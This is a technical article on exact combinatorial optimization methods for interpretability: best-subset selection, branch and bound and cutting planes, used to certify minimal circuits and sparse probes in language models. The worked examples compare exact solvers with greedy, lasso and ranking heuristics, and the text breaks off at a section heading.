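# Exact Combinatorial Optimization for Certifying Interpretability Findings

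## What is being selected when researchers locate part of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, including which internal parts take part in a behaviour and what each of them does. Researchers often report their findings as a selection of a few parts from the many thousands in a network. They might report that five neurons track whether a text is in French, or that a few dozen connections compare two numbers. They usually search for such a set with a shortcut that finds a good one quickly but does not prove that no better or smaller set exists. Exact combinatorial optimization is the branch of mathematics and computing concerned with finding the best of a finite number of options, by a stated criterion, and proving that no other option is better. Interpretability researchers have applied its methods to the internal parts of models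 since at least 2023.

### Components, patching and faithfulness

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a stack of layers, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position. The numbers these parts produce on a particular input are their activations. A component is any part a researcher can keep or remove: a neuron, a head, a connection between two heads, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary.

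A language model should continue the prompt "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts of this kind to study Llama 3.1 8B. To find where the model represents the information that the subject is plural, a researcher can collect activations for many singular and plural subjects and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe is limited to a few neurons, the neurons selected for it give some evidence of where the information is. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained sparse probes of this kind for more than 100 properties of text in seven models.

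A successful probe shows that information can be read from the model, but not that the model uses it. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled single neurons that tracked facts about people, such as gender or occupation, the model's ability to classify those people hardly declined.

Patching tests whether the model uses a component's activation. The researcher replaces the activation with another value, runs the rest of the computation, and observes the effect on the output. The replacement may be zero, the component's mean over a dataset, or its value on a different prompt, here "The parent". Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer the last option in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that zeros and means can push a network into states that never occur when it runs normally.

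A circuit is a subset of the components that, according to the researcher, carries out the behaviour. To test it, the researcher patches everything outside it and checks whether "are" still beats "is". Let *m* be the average difference between the two logits. Arora and colleagues define faithfulness as

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)]

where *m*(nothing) is the difference that remains with every component patched. Suppose the full model scores 5, the fully patched model 1 and the circuit 4.6. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9, and a value of 1 would mean that it reproduces the whole effect. Other researchers compare all the next-token probabilities at once, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. That gives an error, which is zero when circuit and model agree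 completely.

### The selection problem

Probing and circuit-finding pose the same mathematical problem. There is a set of *n* candidate components, and the researcher wants a subset *S*. With a budget of *k* components, the task is to

minimise *L*(*S*) over all *S* with |*S*| ≤ *k*

where |*S*| is the number of components in *S*, and the loss *L* is a probe's classification loss or a circuit's faithfulness error. Statisticians know the probe version as best-subset selection. Alternatively the researcher fixes a tolerance τ for the faithfulness error *E* and asks how small the set can get:

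minimise |*S*| over all *S* with *E*(*S*) ≤ τ

For instance, *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) accepts a circuit when its KL divergence from the full model is less than a fifth of the divergence caused by patching everything.

Adding a neuron to a probe cannot worsen its best achievable training loss, because the classifier can give that neuron a weight of zero. Circuits lack this guarantee because their components interfere with one another. Tsui and colleagues point out that their test can reject a circuit that contains an acceptable one, so rejecting a circuit does not rule out every smaller one inside it.

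Trying every subset would identify the best one, but it can take too long. With 50 candidates and *k* = 8, there are 536,878,650 subsets, and a computer that evaluated a million per second would finish in nine minutes. With 1,024 candidates, there are about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ subsets, and the same computer would need about 900,000 years. Both candidate counts come from Gurnee and colleagues, who cut each layer down to the 1,024 neurons whose mean activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and kept only 50 for their exact method. A whole layer of their largest model has 16,384 neurons.

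Circuits are harder still, since nobody knows the right size in advance. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that Tsui and colleagues studied, has 476 attention heads and MLP blocks, which makes 2⁴⁷⁶ possible circuits, or roughly 10¹⁴³. Even a known circuit can have too many subsets to enumerate. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which presents a method for retraining models so that their circuits shrink, reports that this was true of all 19 ordinary circuits in its comparison and that enumeration was possible only after the retraining. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance quickly, though solvers often do far better than enumeration.

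### The usual shortcuts

The shortcut that takes the least compute is ranking. The researcher gives every component an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes, and keeps the top *k*. For a probe, the score may be the difference in a neuron's mean activation between the two classes. For a circuit, it is usually the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the activation, multiplied by the size of the change that patching would make. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that one such method scores every connection in a model with two forward passes and one backward pass, while patching needs a separate run for each connection.

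The value of a set of components is not the sum of their individual scores. Two neurons that carry the same information may both score highly, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. *APP* (2025) found that an importance-based pruning method often removed attention heads that the task required, and that pruning produced much larger circuits than patching individual paths did.

Greedy selection measures again after each change. It either adds the component that helps most at each step or starts from the full model and removes components that contribute little. An early example is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced by Conmy and colleagues. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges are connections between components, and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt, which does not require the behaviour, and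 computes the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This is good evidence that the method finds real structure, but it doesn't show whether 60 edges would have been enough. ACDC never restores a deleted edge, so the result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges. Conmy and colleagues saw this in one of their experiments, and Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to order and threshold among the method's weaknesses.

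A third approach replaces the yes-or-no choice with a sliding one. Each component gets a gate between 0 (patched) and 1 (kept), and gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts all the gates together to minimise

faithfulness loss + λ × (average gate value)

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses an objective of this form, with the KL divergence as its loss. The second term is an L1 penalty, which the lasso in statistics also uses to drive coefficients to zero, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes keeping a component. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also uses an L1 penalty, training masks over attention heads and MLP neurons for 2,500 steps.

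The penalty depends on the total opening of the gates, so two half-open gates add as much to it as one open gate. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older mask method for comparison with ACDC and rounded each gate to 0 or 1 at the end of training. The rounded circuit can behave differently from the blend that training optimised, and Barez and colleagues add that the outcome varies with chance and with settings such as the learning rate.

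### What can be exact

"Exact" can describe the choice of a subset, the check that the subset is faithful, or a bound on how small a faithful subset can be. A study may be exact in any one of these ways without being exact in the others.

The choice is exact when a solver proves that no allowed subset does better on the given objective. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) formulates circuit-finding this way, as an integer linear program. Each edge has a variable that equals 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 if not. The solver looks for at most *k* edges with the highest total attribution score, subject to constraints that keep the circuit connected. However, each score is an estimate for a single edge, and the total is a surrogate objective that stands in for faithfulness, which is too hard to optimise directly. The circuit with the highest total may therefore not be the most faithful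 one of that size.

Checking faithfulness is ordinarily a matter of measurement. Arora and colleagues selected their circuits on 300 pairs of prompts per task and tested them on 40 others. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, put a proof in place of the measurement, for image-recognition networks. They require that

‖*f*_circuit(*z*) − *f*_model(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every input *z* in a region

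so that the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's on infinitely many inputs that nobody has run. A circuit can pass this test and be ten times larger than it needs to be.

To show that no smaller circuit exists, a researcher needs a lower bound on circuit size. Suppose a solver proves that no circuit with fewer than 12 components passes the test, and the best circuit anyone has found has 15. The smallest circuit then has between 12 and 15 components, and the difference of 3 is the optimality gap. Once the gap is zero, the researcher can call the best circuit found the smallest. Each such proof is a certificate, and it holds only for the objective, candidate components, and dataset or region of inputs used in the proof.

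### What a failed search shows

Finding a small faithful circuit with a heuristic proves that one exists, but finding only large ones doesn't rule out a small one, because the heuristic has checked only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network. It has two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components whose outputs combine by exclusive-or, which yields 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One component outputs *x*₂, two output *x*₁, two output the exclusive-or of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the last always outputs 0. Identical components cancel in pairs, so the network outputs *x*₂, and the component that outputs *x*₂ could produce the same output alone. Greedy deletion from the full network never reduces it to that component, whatever order it follows. It can remove the component that outputs 0, but then removing any other single component changes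 the result, so it stops at five because it can't remove a cancelling pair in one step.

A minimal set, meaning one that no longer works if anything is removed, is not always the smallest. One copy of *x*₁ and one copy of the exclusive-or together also produce *x*₂, and neither does so alone, but this pair is twice the size of the smallest solution.

Real networks produce the same kind of failure. Tsui and colleagues searched Qwen3-1.7B for circuits that suffice to answer multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects. For each subject, they held all methods to the same number of components, except an ACDC-style greedy search, which kept whatever size it stopped at. On the prompts used for the search, rankings by attribution score and by weight size found no sufficient circuit, and neither did a learned mask. The greedy search and the team's own method, which learns to propose circuits from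 the pass-or-fail result of the faithfulness test, both succeeded. Someone who had tried only rankings and masks might have wrongly concluded that no circuit of that size was sufficient.

The choice of heuristic can also distort comparisons between models. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) pruned the same small networks in two ways, by the size of each neuron's outgoing weights and by greedy deletion. A change to the training rule made the circuits 12 times larger when pruned by weight size and 2.4 times larger when pruned greedily. Much of the apparent 12-fold growth came from the ranking, because the new rule left the neurons with nearly equal weights, so weight size no longer showed which neurons the computation needed. The smallest circuits may have grown by more or less than 2.4 times, because each greedy circuit could be larger, by an unknown margin, than the smallest one that would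 pass the same test.

Redundancy is another cause. If two components back each other up, removing either one changes nothing, and both look useless. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found this in learned features that stand in for the MLP layers of two small language models. Most features had no effect when removed one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect, and the ACDC-style method in the comparison could only rank the rest at random.

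Sometimes researchers find only large circuits because of the candidates they chose, not because of how they searched. Many had believed that circuits of individual neurons could not be sparse, so they turned to learned features. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP as candidates instead of its outputs, which earlier work had used, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. With a better attribution score, about 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, even though the method still simply kept the top *k* neurons. An exact solver might have correctly proved that the old candidates contained no small circuit, but that proof would not have ruled out a small circuit among the new ones.

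## How can a solver prove that no better subset exists?

Greedy selection and the L1 heuristic can both miss the best subset even with only three candidates. Suppose a researcher records three neurons on three prompts and wants the two that best predict some property *y* of the prompts, where

*x*₁ = (1, 0, 0), *x*₂ = (0, 1, 0), *x*₃ = (0.566, 0.566, 0.6), *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ = (1, 1, 0)

The probe here is a linear regression, which multiplies each selected neuron's activation by a weight and adds the results. Its squared error is the sum of the squared differences between its output and *y*. With no neurons, the error is 1² + 1² = 2, and the share of *y* that a probe explains is the fraction of this error that it removes. The pair {*x*₁, *x*₂}, with a weight of 1 on each neuron, removes all of it.

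### A worked failure

A neuron *x* used alone reduces the error by (*x*·*y*)²/(*x*·*x*), where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The reduction is 1 for either *x*₁ or *x*₂, which is 50% of the total error. For *x*₃ it is 1.132²/1.0007 = 1.2805, or 64.0%, so greedy selection takes *x*₃ first.

By symmetry, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equally good second choices, so suppose greedy selection adds *x*₁. The weight on *x*₁ can bring the error on the first prompt to zero whatever the weight on *x*₃, so *x*₃ only has to fit the other two prompts. The target on those prompts is (1, 0) and the activations of *x*₃ are (0.566, 0.6), so *x*₃ removes 0.566²/(0.566² + 0.6²) = 0.471 of the squared error there. The pair removes 1.471 out of 2, or 73.5%. Greedy selection never drops *x*₃, so it ends at 73.5% even though 100% was possible.

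The lasso chooses all the weights at once, by minimising

½ × (squared error) + λ × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + |*w*₃|)

As the penalty λ falls, the solution passes through three stages:

| Penalty | *w*₁ and *w*₂ | *w*₃ | Nonzero set |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ ≥ 1.132 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.828 ≤ λ < 1.132 | 0 | (1.132 − λ)/1.0007 | {*x*₃} |
| 0 < λ < 0.828 | 1 − 1.2075λ | 0.3667λ | all three |

We can check the last row from the errors its weights leave on the three prompts, which are λ, λ and −0.22λ. At a lasso solution, every neuron with a positive weight must have a dot product of exactly λ with these errors. The dot product is λ for *x*₁ and *x*₂, and 1.132λ − 0.132λ = λ for *x*₃.

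So the nonzero set is never {*x*₁, *x*₂} at any positive penalty. One unit of weight on *x*₃ replaces 0.566 units on each of the other two, or 1.132 in total, which reduces the penalized weight by 0.132. It also adds an error on the third prompt, but that error grows with the square of *w*₃, so when *w*₃ is small enough, the penalty falls by more than the error rises.

Ranking the weights does recover the pair. At λ = 0.01 the weights are 0.988, 0.988 and 0.004, and the two largest belong to *x*₁ and *x*₂. This works for any λ below about 0.635. Greedy deletion from the full set also succeeds here, because dropping *x*₃ does not make the result worse. But a researcher who did not already know the best pair could not tell from these procedures alone which of them had found it. Here, the researcher could find out by trying all three pairs. For larger problems, a solver has to rule out subsets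 without evaluating them.

### Writing the choice as a mixed-integer program

Statisticians long regarded best-subset selection as intractable, and the standard software could handle about 30 candidate variables. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, rewrote the problem in a form that general-purpose solvers accept. Each candidate *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ and a switch *z*ᵢ, and the solver must

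minimise ‖*y* − *Xw*‖²

subject to −*Mz*ᵢ ≤ *w*ᵢ ≤ *Mz*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ ∈ {0, 1}, and *z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ ≤ *k*

Here *X* holds the activations, with one column per neuron, and ‖*y* − *Xw*‖² is the squared error. The constraint forces a neuron's weight to 0 when its switch is 0, and lets it take any value between −*M* and *M* when the switch is 1. The last constraint allows at most *k* switches to be on. People call this a big-M formulation because *M* is usually large.

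The program is equivalent to best-subset selection only if *M* is at least as large as every weight in the best solution, and nobody knows those weights in advance. If *M* is too small, it excludes that solution, and the solver may prove that a worse subset is optimal. In the three-neuron example, the best pair is {*x*₁, *x*₂}, which needs weights of 1. With *M* = 0.2, that pair has an error of 1.2800 and {*x*₁, *x*₃} has an error of 1.2725, so the solver would choose the wrong pair. A very large *M* is safe but makes the proof slower, as the next part explains.

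Bertsimas and colleagues give several ways to set *M*. When there are more samples than candidates, they take a reasonably good subset and calculate how large each weight could be in any model whose error is no higher. The best subset's weights must lie within those limits, so an *M* set this way cannot exclude it. They also suggest multiplying the largest weight in a good heuristic solution by 1.1, 1.5 or 2. This works well in practice but is not guaranteed to give a large enough *M*, so a certificate that uses it holds only for weights up to that *M*. Another formulation avoids *M* by giving the solver the constraint that *w*ᵢ and 1 − *z*ᵢ cannot both be nonzero.

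### Branch and bound

Solvers handle such programs with a method called branch and bound, explained step by step in *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a guide from Gurobi, which makes a widely used commercial solver. The solver first drops the requirement that switches be whole numbers and lets each one take any value from 0 to 1. This easier problem is called the relaxation. It still allows every genuine subset, along with many fractional mixtures, so its minimum is a lower bound on the error of the best subset.

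If all the switches in the relaxed solution are 0 or 1, the solver has the answer. Otherwise it picks a fractional switch and branches, creating one subproblem with the switch at 0 and another with it at 1. It relaxes each in turn, and the subproblems form a tree. The solver keeps the best subset it has found with every switch at 0 or 1, called the incumbent. When the lower bound for a subproblem is worse than the incumbent's value, no subset in that part of the tree can be better than the incumbent, so the solver prunes that part.

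For example, suppose the task is to find the best single neuron of the three (*k* = 1), with *M* = 1.2, and a heuristic has already supplied *x*₃ as the incumbent, with an error of 2 − 1.2805, or 0.719.

| Step | Restriction | Lower bound on the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.312 | below 0.719, so branch on *x*₃ |
| 2 | *x*₃ on | 0.719 | one subset left, equal to the incumbent |
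| 3 | *x*₃ off | 0.320 | below 0.719, so branch on *x*₁ |
| 4 | *x*₃ off, *x*₁ on | 1.000 | prune |
| 5 | *x*₃ off, *x*₁ off | 1.000 | prune |

In step 1 the relaxed switches are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, a mixture that no single neuron could match. The lower bound for the whole problem is the smallest bound among the subproblems still at the ends of the tree. It starts at 0.312, rises to 0.320 after the first branching and reaches 0.719 at the end. The optimality gap is then zero, which proves *x*₃ is the best single neuron.

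The choice of *M* affects the bound in step 1. With *M* = 2, the relaxation could turn *x*₁ and *x*₂ halfway on, give each the full weight of 1 and reach an error of 0. A lower bound of 0 is useless because squared error is never negative.

The lasso is closely related to this first step. With fractional switches, the constraints in the big-M program reduce to two limits on the weights. No weight can exceed *M* in size, and the sizes cannot add up to more than *Mk*. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that keeping only the second limit gives the form of the lasso that caps the sum of the weights' sizes instead of penalising it. The exact method therefore starts with a relaxation slightly stronger than the lasso, which it uses only as a bound before continuing.

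Solving five relaxations to compare three neurons is more work than trying each neuron. Pruning saves work when a branch contains many subsets. With 50 candidates and *k* = 8, for example, 84% of the subsets leave out any given neuron. If the relaxation without that neuron has a bound worse than the incumbent, solving that one relaxation eliminates all of those subsets.

How often this happens depends on the data, and proving that a subset is the best usually takes much longer than finding it. On a diabetes dataset with 350 samples and 64 variables, Bertsimas and colleagues found the best subsets of six and seven variables within a few seconds. The solver then needed 10 to 20 minutes to raise the lower bound far enough to certify them.

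### Making sure that a bound is valid

Any allowed subset gives an upper bound on the best possible loss, but a lower bound takes more care. *A Generic Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for ℓ0-Penalized Problems with Supplementary Material* (Elvira, Guyard and Herzet, 2025) explains why. Solvers approach the minimum of a relaxation gradually and from above. If a solver stops early to save time, its current value may be higher than the true minimum, and pruning on that value could discard the best subset.

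Duality solves this problem. Each of these relaxations has a dual, a companion problem that maximises a different function, whose value at any point is at most the minimum of the relaxation. A solver can therefore stop at any time, evaluate the dual function at a well-chosen point and use the result as a safe lower bound.

The solver in Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026), *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, stops solving a relaxation early once it can tell whether to prune the branch. If the dual value rises above the incumbent's loss, the solver prunes the branch. If the relaxation's own value falls to the incumbent's loss or below, finishing the calculation could not justify pruning, so the solver stops and branches.

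### Cutting planes for classification

Most probes classify instead of predicting a number, so they use a classification loss such as the logistic loss or the hinge loss (the loss of a support vector machine). Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, developed an exact method for this case, in which the solver searches over supports alone. A support *s* is a list of zeros and ones recording which neurons the probe may use. Its cost is the loss of the best probe on those neurons plus an L2 penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights:

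*c*(*s*) = min over *w*, *b* of Σᵢ ℓ(*y*ᵢ, *w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*) + (1/2γ)‖*w*‖²

Here *x*ᵢ holds the selected activations on example *i*, *b* is a constant that the probe adds, and γ controls the penalty, which is stronger when γ is smaller. For any one support, this is an ordinary probe that standard software trains quickly, but the large number of supports makes the search difficult.

The method depends on *c* being convex, or bowl-shaped, when the entries of *s* can take any value between 0 and 1. Bertsimas and colleagues prove this by rewriting the cost with duality:

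*c*(*s*) = max over α of −Σᵢ ℓ̂(*y*ᵢ, αᵢ) − (γ/2) Σⱼ *s*ⱼ(*X*ⱼ·α)²

Here α has one entry per example, and its entries must sum to zero. *X*ⱼ contains neuron *j*'s activations on the examples, and ℓ̂ is the Fenchel conjugate of the loss. For any fixed α, the expression is linear in *s*. A maximum of linear functions is convex, and a convex function is never below its tangents.

Training a probe on one support *s*ₜ therefore gives information about all the others. The optimal α for that probe also yields the slope of *c* in each direction, *g*ⱼ = −(γ/2)(*X*ⱼ·α)², at no extra cost. The tangent is a linear inequality that every support must satisfy:

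*c*(*s*) ≥ *c*(*s*ₜ) + Σⱼ *g*ⱼ(*s*ⱼ − *s*ₜⱼ)

An inequality of this kind is called a cut, or cutting plane. The algorithm alternates between training probes and collecting cuts:

1. Train the probe on the current support, and record its cost and slopes.
2. Add the resulting cut to the list.
3. Solve a master program, which finds the support of at most *k* neurons with the lowest cost that all the cuts so far allow. That lowest value is a lower bound for every support.
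4. Stop if the bound has reached the best cost found. Otherwise return to step 1 with the support that the master program proposed.

The same derivation covers the squared loss, so the three neurons can illustrate it. Take half the squared error as the loss, γ = 1, *k* = 2 and no constant *b*, and start from the greedy pair {*x*₁, *x*₃}. Its cost is 0.5542, and the cut is

*c*(*s*) ≥ 0.7288 − 0.0682*s*₁ − 0.2730*s*₂ − 0.1064*s*₃

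This cut gives a lower bound of 0.3494 on the objective value of {*x*₂, *x*₃} and 0.3876 on that of {*x*₁, *x*₂}. The master program selects {*x*₂, *x*₃} because its bound is lower, but its true objective value is also 0.5542. Its cut is the same as the first with *x*₁ and *x*₂ exchanged. {*x*₁, *x*₂} now has the lowest remaining bound, and its true objective value is 0.5000. The cuts now give every other support a bound of at least 0.5542, so the overall lower bound is 0.5000, the gap is zero, and {*x*₁, *x*₂} is optimal.

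The algorithm had to train a probe on every pair in this tiny case, but on larger problems it can train probes on only a minute fraction of the possible supports. Bertsimas and colleagues ran it on synthetic data with 1,000 features, 30 of which determined the answer, which gave about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ possible supports. With plenty of samples, the algorithm needed fewer than 20 cuts and finished in seconds. With few samples, it generated thousands of cuts and hit a three-minute time limit. More data made the problem easier, probably because the best support was easier to distinguish from the others.

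In practice, the solver adds cuts to a single branch-and-bound tree as the search proceeds, so it doesn't have to repeat earlier work by starting a new master program after each cut.

### What a timeout leaves

When a solver runs out of time, it returns its incumbent and a lower bound on the loss, along with the gap between them. Suppose the incumbent has a loss of 0.50 and the bound is 0.45. The solver has proved that no subset has a loss below 0.45. The incumbent may already be the best subset, or another may be better by up to 0.05. Solvers usually express this as a relative gap, here 0.05/0.50, or 10%. The gap limits how much a better subset could reduce the loss, but that subset could still contain entirely different neurons.

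Even a completed run proves optimality only to within a small tolerance. According to Gurobi's *MIP Logging*, the solver stops once the relative gap falls below a value that the user can set. Liu and colleagues set it to one in a million.

Solvers can give very different guarantees for the same incumbent. Liu and colleagues looked for the best 10 of 4,735 variables in a dataset from the bank Santander, with a limit of two hours. They started Gurobi and MOSEK, another commercial solver, from the solution their own method had found. Gurobi never got past the first relaxation and finished with a gap of 100%. When the loss cannot be negative, a 100% gap requires no computation, because zero is always a valid lower bound. MOSEK's gap was 0.52%, and their own method reached 0.01%. On a different machine, that method closed the gap completely in 97 minutes.

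A timeout may not matter to someone who only wants a good probe. Bertsimas and colleagues report that their time limit had little effect on how well the selected features performed, because the algorithm found the optimal support early and spent most of its time raising the lower bound. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) applied optimal sparse probing, a version of the cutting-plane method for interpretability, to sparse autoencoder features in an image-generating model. Baker limited each solve to 50 pre-screened features and 60 seconds, and used the best support found in that time. That support may well be optimal, but this is proved only if the solve closes the gap. A researcher claiming that no better set of features exists therefore needs to report the gap along with the features.

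### How the L2 penalty changes speed and the answer

The L2 penalty in the cutting-plane method also makes proofs faster. In the experiments by Bertsimas and colleagues, computing time rose as γ increased, which weakens the penalty. The penalty also helps branch and bound. Liu and colleagues replace each penalty term λ₂*w*ᵢ² in the relaxation with λ₂*w*ᵢ²/*z*ᵢ, which is known as the perspective relaxation. The penalty stays the same for a neuron that is fully on, but is ten times larger for a neuron with its switch at 0.1. Penalizing fractional solutions more heavily moves the lower bound closer to the loss of an actual subset. The replacement has no effect if λ₂ is zero.

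Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models*, give a formula that shows why curvature helps. Consider the loss as a function *f* of one weight, with an L2 penalty of λ₂ times the weight squared. Measuring its value and slope at any point *x* is enough to bound its minimum:

minimum ≥ *f*(*x*) − slope²/(4λ₂)

With a slope of 2 and λ₂ = 1, the minimum is at most 1 below the current value. With λ₂ = 0.01, it could be as much as 100 below, so the bound is too loose to be much use. Liu and colleagues use the formula in a fast heuristic to reject unpromising features without computing their best weights. The heuristic doesn't certify its result, but they suggest giving that result to an exact solver as a starting point. A good incumbent lets the solver prune more from the beginning.

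However, a certificate from a penalised problem shows that a subset has the lowest sum of loss and penalty, which may not be the subset with the lowest loss. In the three-neuron example with γ = 0.25, this sum is 0.800 for {*x*₁, *x*₂} and 0.795 for {*x*₁, *x*₃}. An exact solver would correctly prove that {*x*₁, *x*₃} is optimal, although it explains only 73.5% of *y* and {*x*₁, *x*₂} explains 100%. The strong penalty favours *x*₃ because *x*₃ lines up better with *y*, so a small weight on it reduces the loss more. Once γ exceeds about 0.335, {*x*₁, *x*₂} has the lower sum.

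Researchers normally choose γ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on examples held back from training. Bertsimas and colleagues start with a low value and keep doubling it. They found that higher values were sometimes worth testing, but the solver could reach its time limit on them, so the γ that predicts best is not always one for which the solver can finish a proof quickly.

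### Why bounds need structure

All of these proofs use a calculation on one subset to learn something about many. For probes, this works because convexity guarantees that a solver can find the true minimum of a relaxation, and that a tangent at one support lies below the objective value at all the others. Without convexity, these guarantees can fail. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to minimise the number of mistakes, a loss that jumps from 0 to 1. Their dual problem then has a value of minus infinity, a valid but useless lower bound.

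Additive scores also let a solver rule out circuits without checking each one. Suppose a circuit may contain at most ten edges and the aim is to maximise their total attribution score. The solver has chosen eight edges with a total score of 10, and the two highest scores among the remaining edges are 3 and 2. Adding two more edges can therefore bring the total to at most 15. If the best circuit found so far scores 16, the solver can discard every way of completing this selection from the remaining edges. Further constraints, such as requiring the edges to connect, cannot raise this maximum, so the bound remains valid.

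Running a model with some components patched measures the faithfulness error of one circuit. Without further assumptions, that measurement gives a solver no information about any other circuit. A researcher could test every circuit but one, see them all fail, and still not know whether the last would pass. A proof based on such measurements alone therefore has to cover every circuit in question.

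Allowing gates to take values between 0 and 1 lets a solver compute the slope of the faithfulness loss, but it does not make the loss convex. A tangent to a nonconvex loss can lie above the loss at some other circuit, so a cut based on that tangent could exclude the best circuit.

Even a weaker property than convexity would help, such as a guarantee that adding components never makes a circuit worse. A researcher could then patch a single attention head, see the rest of the model fail the faithfulness test, and conclude that every passing circuit contains that head. That one measurement would eliminate half of the candidate circuits. But components can interfere with one another, so a smaller circuit without that head might still pass.

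A proof about circuits therefore needs another source of structure. Researchers can optimise an additive surrogate objective, such as the total attribution score, though the proof then concerns the surrogate. They can reduce the number of components until they can test every circuit. Or they can use verification software, which works from the network's weights instead of sampled outputs. Combined with minimum hitting sets, verification can supply a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

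## Do provably optimal probes find better neurons and features?

Probes are usually trained with convex losses, which give them the structure that optimality proofs need. This makes them well suited to comparing exact selection with the usual heuristics. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons in 2023, and Baker did it for sparse-autoencoder features in November 2026. In both studies, the exact method did about as well as much simpler ones, and sometimes worse.

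### Greedy selection with a reusable probe

Researchers had described probing as a subset-selection problem before anyone tried to solve it exactly. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, looked for the individual dimensions of a word's representation that encode grammatical properties such as tense and number. They wanted the set of at most *k* dimensions that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood on held-out words. Finding that set is NP-hard in general, so they used greedy selection.

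Even greedy selection takes many training runs when every candidate set needs its own probe. BERT, an early language model, has 768 dimensions per word, so selecting 50 of them would take about 38,000 runs for one property. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this with a probe that they trained only once. For each value of the property, such as past or present, they fit a multivariate Gaussian, which has a mean for every dimension and a covariance for every pair. The Gaussian for a smaller set of dimensions uses the same numbers with the other rows and columns deleted, so they could score any subset without retraining.

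This makes each subset quick to score, but one subset's score does not bound the others' scores, so the search remains greedy. On average across 36 languages, using more than about 35 of BERT's dimensions added little. In fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, about 10 were enough. A better search might have found smaller sets that work as well. The paper also reports a pair of fastText dimensions that carries information about grammatical number in Portuguese. The probe had not favoured this pair because its values do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

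### Optimal sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues introduced optimal sparse probing, which uses the cutting-plane algorithm to select neurons. They applied it to seven language models from the Pythia family, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and are small by 2026 standards. They probed for properties such as a text's language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation. For the phrase "social security", the probe had to separate 2,000 passages ending in the phrase from 8,000 ending in a word pair that shared only one of its words.

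The probe multiplies the selected neurons' activations by weights and adds a constant to get a score. Its hinge loss on one example is

max(0, 1 − *y* × score)

where *y* is 1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent. The solver looks for the *k* neurons that allow the lowest total hinge loss plus an L2 penalty on the weights.

Gurnee and colleagues compared this with several rankings. The simplest ranking scores each neuron by the difference between its mean activation on positive and negative examples. Another uses mutual information, a measure of how much a neuron's activation reveals about the label. For the L1 ranking, they trained a probe on all the candidates with an L1 penalty and kept the neurons with the largest weights.

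For every method, the team then trained a new logistic-regression probe on the selected neurons and calculated its F1 score on test examples. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the true positives that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The table gives averages over models and properties, using the best layer in each case.

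| Selection method | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | Average runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 ranking | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

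Optimal sparse probing scored highest for *k* from 2 to 5, but never by more than 0.005. The L1 ranking was ahead for *k* from 6 to 8. For a single neuron, mean difference scored 0.001 higher than the exact method and took less than a hundredth of the time.

### Why an optimal method can lose

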